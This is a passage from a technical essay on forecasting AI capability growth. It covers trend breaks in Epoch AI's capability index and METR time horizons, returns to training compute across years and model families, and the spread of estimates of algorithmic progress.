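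METR's time horizons give a wider spread of dates:

| Analysis | Measure | Estimated break | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, split by date | ECI | April 2024 | 1.85-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Scale behind the ECI | April 2024 | 1.95-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | Time horizon | During 2024 | 1.75-fold |
| Epoch AI, split by date | Time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4-fold |
| A forum analysis using the BIC | Time horizon | February or March 2024 | – |

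The forum analyst in the last row tested the result by removing a random fifth of the models a few thousand times. A reader with experience of this kind of regression predicted that the date of the bend would vary by several months. The middle half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before mid-May, but the earliest 5% reached back to January 2023. Epoch AI got October from the same measure, even though these estimates seem fairly precise. Resampling shows how much the date depends on individual models, but not how much it depends on the analyst's other choices.

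### Possible causes of the break

RLHF came too early to explain a break in 2024, since OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022. The ECI can't show whether RLHF changed the pace when it arrived, because only two of the 17 frontier models came out before InstructGPT.

Reasoning models seem to have come too late to have caused the April break, since OpenAI released o1-preview five months afterward, in September 2024. The forum analyst raised this objection and added that several models without built-in chains of reasoning were already on the faster trend.

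Some of this mismatch may arise because the fitted line in Epoch AI's date split can bend but can't jump. Suppose nothing changed until 12 September 2024, when reasoning models arrived with a higher level and a steeper slope. On that day, the reasoning line from the type split is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, so a continuous line that followed both would have to bend then, seven months before the first reasoning model.

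Progress in non-reasoning models also sped up, though, which a jump in September can't explain. In Epoch AI's newer data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11.1 points. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but even at the bottom of that interval, the best score rose much faster in the second year. Something was probably improving these models before o1-preview appeared.

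Readers of the forum analysis offered several explanations. One thought that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might have started improving models before developers used it to produce long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected it had benefited from similar training. Other readers pointed to cleaner training data with a growing share of code.

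The analyst then fitted separate lines to models with and without chains of reasoning, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning caused the break. But the analyst conceded that developers might have begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning at the same time. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own split. Heavier reinforcement learning, greater use of inference compute and long written reasoning all spread within a few months of each other, largely in the same models, so release dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

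### A faster pace at an unchanged return on compute

None of these tests uses training compute, so none can show that a tenfold increase in compute now yields more capability than before. In the formula for the time horizon, yearly growth is βg + γ, where β is the return on compute, g is the growth of compute and γ is the yearly gain from software. A rise in any of the three would produce the same break in the capability trend.

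With Whitfill and colleagues' values, β is 0.454 and γ is about 0.25. If training compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, time horizons lengthen about 3.5-fold a year, close to METR's original trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, based on models from 2024 and 2025. Compute growth alone would produce that pace only if training compute grew 45-fold a year, far faster than it has grown. Either a rise in β to 1.15 or a rise in γ to about 0.7 would also be enough.

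These two possibilities look identical in a chart of capability against time, but they have different consequences. If β rose, ten times the compute now makes horizons 14 times as long. If γ rose, it still makes them only 2.8 times as long, and most of the progress comes from software. If compute growth then halved while software progress kept its pace, horizons would lengthen about 4.2-fold a year in the first case and 7.1-fold in the second.

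*METR Time Horizons* leans towards the second reading. It credits the extra progress to methods such as reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of total training compute. If so, capability depends less on compute than older fits suggested. The post also predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that compute and can no longer grow so quickly.

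### Signs of a further acceleration in 2026

Some early evidence pointed to the slowdown the post predicted. One of its readers noticed that METR's 80% time horizon had returned to its earlier slope after o3, although the 50% horizon had not. The ECI also flattened over the summer. On 1 September 2026 the record was still the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June, while Epoch AI's reasoning trend had reached 165.2.

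Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, was instead about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, compared with a trend value of 167.9 for its release date. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 27 points a year, almost double the earlier pace.

However, a single model is weak evidence of a new trend. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model was 173.9 on that date, and about one such model in twenty would score above the interval even if the pace had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score is less likely to be a quirk of one company's model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI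 expects of an employee.

A frontier can also accelerate without any single developer speeding up, if a fast-growing developer overtakes a slower one. Todd describes this effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined revenue growth of frontier companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

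In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR avoided this problem by studying one company from the inside. According to the news site Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline begins around the time of the 2024 break, so any new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

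The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

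Public ECI scores put the speedup closer to the lower figure. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 21.8 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5.2, which is 1.5 times as fast. If the second period ends with Fable 5 in June instead, the ratio is only 1.2, which means that much of the apparent acceleration across the industry comes from the newest models.

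Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence for METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which was right.

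METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. That goes well beyond what the estimate supports, since its range begins at 1.1 and its evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

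According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If better research methods explain it, γ has risen, and a line fitted to capability against compute will become steeper even if β stays the same. With the values above, doubling γ could add nearly 0.4 to the pooled slope, about twice the difference between the slopes of 0.694 and 0.509.

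## Whether the same compute buys the same capability across years

Comparing models that used equal amounts of compute in different years helps separate the return on compute from the effect of better software. If the newer model is better, something other than the amount of compute improved. Repeating the comparison at several levels of compute shows whether the return on compute changed too.

### Telling a level shift from a change of slope

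Suppose that models in an early era gain 10 points of capability for each tenfold increase in compute. In one possible later era, every model scores 5 points higher than an early model trained with the same compute. In another, each tenfold increase adds 15 points instead of 10.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Early era | Later era, level shift | Later era, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
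| 10^24 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Compute needed for 80 points | 10^29 | 10^28.5 | 10^27 |

The two later eras look identical at 10^24 FLOP but lead to different forecasts. The level shift is equivalent to half an order of magnitude more compute at any scale. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the shift brings the date forward by about nine months, whatever the threshold. The steeper slope brings the 80-point date forward by about three years, and by more for higher thresholds.

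Separating the effect of compute from the effect of the year requires both small and large models from each era. Frontier models alone aren't enough, because the largest models of the early years were small by later standards.

Ho and colleagues found that the same training compute yields more capability than it used to. They started from models that had once been at the frontier, collected later models whose training compute was within a factor of 1.4 of theirs, and measured how fast the best score rose. It rose at all 19 compute levels they examined, by 0.1 to 1.6 of their units a year. The median was 0.4 units a year, or about 10 ECI points, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole.

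The gains show no clear pattern as compute increases, so they don't suggest a change in slope. But the groups are small, neighbouring groups share models, and the two groups at the highest compute contain only three models each. Ho and colleagues judged their data insufficient to test whether software helps large models more than small ones. Models released around the same time can also differ widely in how much compute they need for similar performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

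### Thousands of open models in four periods

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide much more data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Most of their analysis relies on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. It covered six benchmarks:

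- IFEval, on following precise instructions
- MATH Level 5, on hard competition mathematics
- MMLU-Pro, on knowledge of academic subjects
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- BBH, on logic and language puzzles
- MuSR, on multistep reasoning about short stories

Each model's compute figure is the pre-training compute of the base model it was built from. Hundreds of fine-tuned versions can share one base model, and their scores vary widely. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary near the top of the range, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed:

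boundary = y0 + L × sigmoid(a + b × log10 of compute)

Here y0 is the curve's lowest level, L is its total rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it, which pushes the curve towards the best scores.

They avoided using the highest score because it tends to rise as more models enter the ranking, and because one anomalous model can set it. For example, a fine-tuned version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%.

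The leaderboard models fell into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would fall on or below the older boundary. The coverage error is the actual share minus 98%.

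On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points in all three tests. Across all six benchmarks, the average absolute error was only slightly larger on the following period (2.2 points) than on the period used for fitting (1.8 points).

Coverage is a weak test, though. An error of −2 points means that 4% of the newer models beat the old boundary, twice the intended share, but it doesn't show by how much. A decline would barely register, because coverage can't exceed 100% and the error therefore can't exceed +2 points. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average. A second measure, which accounts for distance from the curve, was also stable on the four benchmarks. This makes a large upward shift unlikely, but both measures could have missed smaller changes.

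The mathematics boundary kept rising. On the earliest test, too many newer models exceeded the old curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Training after pre-training helps most on these two benchmarks. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. The compute figure leaves out this later training, so improving it or using more compute for it looks like more capability from the same compute.

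### Newer models and the missing frontier

The four periods end in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models were released. Zhang and colleagues extended the test by running the same benchmarks on about 2,400 more open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best results on most tasks, and MATH Level 5 was again the main exception.

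On that benchmark, the boundary advanced mainly among models with the most compute and hardly moved among smaller ones. This pattern resembles a steeper slope more than a level shift. However, the evidence is limited, and several of the models built on the newest base models are outliers.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models tended to start solving tasks at smaller inference budgets on every benchmark it tested. They also gained more from each further increase in budget, but only on some of the benchmarks.

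The many new evaluations in the 2025–2026 extension also provide better evidence about small models, and about new ways of fine-tuning old models, than about large recent ones. Zhang and colleagues list the base models behind 1,346 of these evaluations, and most are older ones such as Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Three newer families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3, account for 171, and the versions listed have at most four billion parameters.

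Closed frontier models are mostly absent from this data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate boundary to a smaller set that includes them, using public data from Epoch AI and other sources. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest did not. They didn't compare periods for these models, so they haven't tested whether the stability they found among open models also holds at the frontier.

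An older version of the leaderboard gave different results. By the third of its four periods, scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving, and extra compute brought little or no gain except on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks were too old or that test material had leaked into training data. If so, an analyst who fitted each period separately would see scaling efficiency collapse largely because of the tests.

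The results also depend on holding compute constant rather than model size. In another fit, the top score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in the data. Part of this improvement comes from extra compute, because developers now train small models on much more text than before.

### An earlier shift in the level

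A longer comparison does find a large change. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 open and closed models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10 of compute + period effect + developer effect

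The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The period effect is a level shift in the log-odds, and dividing it by the slope converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The effect for the last of the three periods was 0.69, equivalent to 0.88 orders of magnitude. An average model from that period therefore did as well as one from the first period with 7.5 times as much compute. On MATH Level 5, the shift was equivalent to 11 times as much compute.

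Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between periods and found no statistically significant change. This supports a level shift, but the slope is uncertain even with all the periods combined. Its standard error of 0.19 gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. Slopes for single periods are likely to be even less certain, so the test could have missed a sizeable change.

The timing helps reconcile this result with the stable boundaries. Relative to the period that ended in September 2023, the effect was 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for July 2024 to March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, the whole shift had occurred by the middle period. Zhang and colleagues put every model up to June 2024 into their first period, which hides that shift. Their other three periods fall within the months when Mertens and colleagues found no further gain.

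Neither dataset includes data from as far back as GPT-3 in 2020. They cover the later human-feedback era and the start of the reasoning era, so they can't show whether the same compute produced more or less capability before RLHF.

The same regression shows how an effect of scale can be mistaken for a change over time. Among models from major developers, the slope was 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. Later eras contain more large models, so fitting a straight line to each era would produce a falling slope even if a single flattening curve described every year equally well.

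Poor compute estimates may account for some of this flattening. The dataset lists GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Figures for the large proprietary models come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are highly uncertain. If the largest models used less compute than the dataset lists, the true slope at the top is steeper than it appears. Removing these models did not change the main conclusions.

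### Slopes within model families

Models in a family differ in size but are trained in much the same way. Comparing them largely holds software constant, so the slope comes closer to the effect of compute alone.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this idea to combine model families that a single trend line against compute fitted badly. The paper collected scores on eight kinds of benchmark for 77 base models from 21 families. One weighted average of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. The same few averages could therefore describe the capabilities of families with very different training methods.

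Within each family whose compute Ruan and colleagues could estimate, the main average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so the equation gives each one its own level and slope. Ruan and colleagues could then express any model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This let them include models such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

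The slopes for Meta's model families seem to show a rapid rise in scaling efficiency. The OPT models, from 2022, gained 0.13 units of capability per tenfold increase in compute. The first Llama family gained 0.38 and Llama 2 gained 0.52, both in 2023. The fitted lines for the two Llama families give the same capability, 0.12, at 10^23 FLOP, but Llama 2 leads by 0.48 to 0.39 at 10^23.7 FLOP. The two lines therefore seem to differ only in slope.

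Much of that difference probably comes from the scale. Ruan and colleagues averaged benchmark scores directly, and a model near the bottom of a test can improve without gaining many marks. OPT used less compute than the Llama models and scored lower. Ho and colleagues, whose method allows for the floor and ceiling of each test, found slopes of 0.18 for the first Llama family and 0.20 for Llama 2, an increase of 11%, compared with 37% on Ruan and colleagues' scale.

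*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) later tested a stricter version of the idea, in which all model families share the same slopes and differ only in level. Using 30 families and 12 benchmarks, it predicted the performance of a family's larger models from its smallest one. The errors were generally similar to or lower than those of competing methods.

This is evidence that common slopes are useful for prediction, but it doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, because a common slope can predict better even if the true slopes differ. Nobody can estimate a family's own slope from only one of its models. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the test with two models per family and got similar results, but a slope drawn through two points is very noisy.

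*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives each family its own underlying abilities. It notes that base models and their post-trained versions may gain differently from extra parameters or training text, in which case one family would have two slopes.

### One slope for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues used the same approach for time horizons. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted 30 data points with one slope for both families and a separate level for each combination of family and benchmark.

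The common slope had an R² of 0.906, measured after removing the differences in level. The points flattened at the highest compute, and Whitfill and colleagues suspected that this was because of how Meta had divided its compute between parameters and text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew.

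To correct for this, they used the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text become, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the loss that each model's size and training text should produce. They then replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of size and text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

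Two model families can have substantially different slopes even when a common slope fits them with a high R². If both followed perfectly straight lines over equal ranges of compute, one with a slope of 0.12 and the other with a slope of 0.20, a common slope would still have an R² of 0.94. Real data also contain other errors, so the slopes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 probably differ by less than in this example, but the fit doesn't show that they are identical.

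The two families also came out only about two months apart, in July and September 2024. Their similarity shows that two developers got comparable returns from compute at about the same time, but not whether those returns had changed since 2023.

### Why Llama 3.1 has a lower slope

The Llama families themselves allow a comparison over time. Ho and colleagues estimated these slopes, given here both in their units per natural-log unit of compute and in approximate ECI points per tenfold increase:

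| Family | Release | Training text, in tokens | Slope | ECI points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | 1 to 1.4 trillion | 0.18 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 0.20 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | About 15 trillion | 0.12 | 7 |

The fall in slope after Llama 2 is large enough to affect forecasts. With software held constant, moving from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take 2.3 orders of magnitude more compute at Llama 2's slope and 3.8 at Llama 3.1's. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, those increases would take 3.5 and 5.8 years. The lower slope also implies much faster software progress, because better software must explain more of the observed improvement.

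Ho and colleagues could not explain the drop. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller Llama 3.1 models (trained them to imitate a larger one). They trusted this estimate less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Training every size on the same text can't explain the fall by itself. Whitfill and colleagues used it to explain the flattening within Llama 3.1, but Meta also trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, and that family has the steepest slope of the three. The first Llama family came close to the same design, with 1 trillion tokens for its two smaller models and 1.4 trillion for its two larger ones.

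Llama 3.1 had a much larger corpus than Llama 2, which might have made the shared design matter more. Its smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, while its 405-billion-parameter model had 37. For Llama 2, the ratio fell from about 290 in the smallest model to 29 in the largest.

The compute-optimality correction can test this idea. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the compute ratio between the largest and smallest Llama 2 models stays at about tenfold. For Llama 3.1, the ratio grows from 51-fold to about 88-fold, because training the smallest model used compute so inefficiently. Spreading the same capability gain over a wider range of compute lowers the slope further, to roughly 0.105. The correction straightens the line within Llama 3.1 but widens the gap between it and Llama 2.

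The work on shared slopes supports the same conclusion. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning ability depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the amount of training text. When every model in a family is trained on the same text, all the extra compute goes into size, which should make the family's slope steeper on reasoning benchmarks.

Help from the largest model is a more plausible explanation. Meta said it used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This would have flattened the slope by raising the lower end of the line without adding to the smaller models' recorded training compute. It could have happened without distillation in pre-training.

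Diminishing returns to compute could also give Llama 3.1 a lower slope than Llama 2, even if nothing had changed between 2023 and 2024. The two families cover almost entirely different ranges of compute, since the smallest Llama 3.1 model used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the largest Llama 2 model. Whitfill and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they allowed the slope to decline with compute, which raised the R² of their corrected fit from 0.949 to 0.972.

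Qwen 2.5 also fits this explanation. Its model sizes span much of both Llama ranges, and Ho and colleagues find an intermediate slope of 0.15 for it when they include distilled models in their analysis.

Measurement error could also account for much of the difference. Ho and colleagues had four models in each family, and across Llama 2's tenfold range of compute, slopes of 0.12 and 0.20 produce total gains that differ by only 0.18 units. The frontier gains that much in about four months, so modest errors at the two ends of the range would be enough to produce the gap.

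But separate evidence makes the lower slope harder to dismiss as a fluke. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizon turns 0.12 into a slope of 0.44 on log-log axes, close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues obtained from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 together. The same conversion gives 0.66 for the first Llama family and 0.74 for Llama 2.

To separate an effect of scale from an effect of time, researchers would need an old and a new model family that cover the same range of compute and were trained without help from larger models. Until they have such a pair, forecasters extrapolating beyond today's largest models have more reason to use the lower slopes, because those come from families that reach higher compute.

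## How algorithms and data change the fit

Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they estimate how much of an improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to software. Any error in the slope against compute therefore carries over into the estimate of software progress. Published estimates of its rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Weak data explain part of that spread, but the estimates also cover different kinds of progress.

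### Two ways to estimate software progress

One method fixes a capability level and tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it. If the first model to reach some score used 10^25 FLOP and another matched it a year later with 10^24, the compute required fell tenfold that year. This method needs few assumptions, but the trend line for each capability level is based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI points to one such line that implies a 30,000-fold fall per year.

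The other method fits one equation to all the models at once, such as the earlier equation for the time horizon, where β is the coefficient on compute and γ is the coefficient on release date. Software progress is then 10^(γ/β) a year, which means that a year of better software helps as much as multiplying compute by that factor.

Ho and colleagues simplified the regression by taking the slope from model families. They wrote capability as k × ln(compute) + b, in which b stands for the quality of a model's software. Three Llama families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly fall in required compute is then:

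exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Using the slope of one family at a time gave estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold, depending on the family, and the uncertainty intervals together ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold.

The range is this wide because compute and software rise together. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 natural-log units, compute supplied 1.5 × k of that growth and software supplied the remainder:

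| Slope k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from software | Implied software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22-fold a year |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold a year |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold a year |

Every row reproduces the same frontier trend. A modest change in the slope has a large effect on the rate, because a lower k also makes each unit of software gain equivalent to more compute. To tell the rows apart, an analyst would need very large models from the early years, and almost none exist.

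### What the published estimates cover

Many forecasts have relied on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.4). Epoch AI gives a much wider interval, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, after a recalculation with updated data. The 2024 paper is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers only pre-training and its data end before reasoning models.

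The highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how quickly later models match an existing capability with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score threshold, it fitted a line to the compute needed to reach that score over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported thresholds was almost 60-fold. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which a reader suspected of driving the result, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

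Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from stronger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate, so a forecaster who adds the catch-up rate to the growth of frontier compute will predict too early a date.

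The table above gives a rough check. If software progress at the frontier were 16-fold a year, k would have to be about 0.13, close to the slope of Llama 3.1. At 60-fold, k would have to be about 0.10, lower than in any of the three Llama families.

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed these estimates and others and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes post-training, which most earlier estimates captured poorly. The figure is a personal judgment that, according to the review, might change from one day to the next.

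Prices also provide a way to estimate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling cost of running open models at a given benchmark score, removed the part due to cheaper hardware and attributed a roughly 3-fold drop per year to better algorithms. But this estimate measures the cost of running models, which distillation lowers directly, and is weak evidence about the cost of training the next frontier model.

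| Estimate | Basis | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Regression, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Llama slopes and frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression, MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | – |
| MIRI | Catch-up at fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 for single lines |
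| Epoch AI | Judgment after a review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference prices of open models | 3-fold | – |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain spread over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

### How developers' choices can bias the estimates

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a problem that affects nearly all estimates based on existing models. The 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. But Mertens and colleagues estimate that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

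Whitfill works through a simplified case in which loss depends only on the amount of training data, the date and the developer's own advantage:

ln(loss) = constant − β × [ln(data) + r × years + ε]

Here β is the return on data, r is the yearly rate of software progress, and ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The analyst can't observe ε, so the regression omits it. This causes no bias if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. But developers decide how far to scale a model after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

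Suppose a company with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest training run, while a rival with weaker methods tries to compensate with scale. The largest runs then tend to have the worst software. This makes scale look less useful than it is, so the regression underestimates β and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which makes software progress look too fast. If the companies with the largest runs also have the best methods, the bias reverses and software progress looks too slow.

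The bias could be large. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when ε and data had a correlation of −0.5, and as 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. There is little evidence on whether the real correlation is positive or negative. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models seemed to be less efficient, which would exaggerate software progress, but their estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

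Whitfill also compares the β of about 0.37 from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed with the β of about 0.04 from the 2024 paper's regression. The rate of software progress is the coefficient on time divided by β, so if 0.37 is correct, the regression's rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of its models.

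The ninefold figure corrects only β, although selection distorts the coefficient on time as well. Whitfill's proof implies a fuller relation, with growth rates in natural-log units:

estimated r + data growth = (true r + data growth) × (true β / estimated β)

The 2024 paper's estimate of r was about 0.9, and the simulation results imply data growth of about 0.95 a year. If selection had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, the true r would be about −0.75, meaning software became much worse every year. Selection therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two values of β.

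Even so, the true r could be 0.1, a ninth of the estimate, if the regression understates β by a factor of only 1.8. Moderate selection could therefore make slow software progress look fast.

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or natural experiments in which something outside a developer's control changes its compute. Slopes estimated within model families avoid part of the problem, but comparisons of software quality between families still depend on which developers trained which models.

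### Innovations that help more at larger scale

Most of these estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A constant gain shifts the line without changing its slope, while a gain that grows with compute makes the line steeper.

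Ablation experiments removed or replaced one component of a modern Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The components included the activation function, normalization, the encoding of word positions and the optimizer. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Multiplying the separate gains overstated their combined effect. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7-fold, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

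Gundlach and colleagues then trained each architecture at a range of sizes. They fitted a power law to the part of the loss that training can reduce:

reducible loss = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one. A larger exponent means extra compute lowers the loss faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. With these exponents, this ratio grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold.

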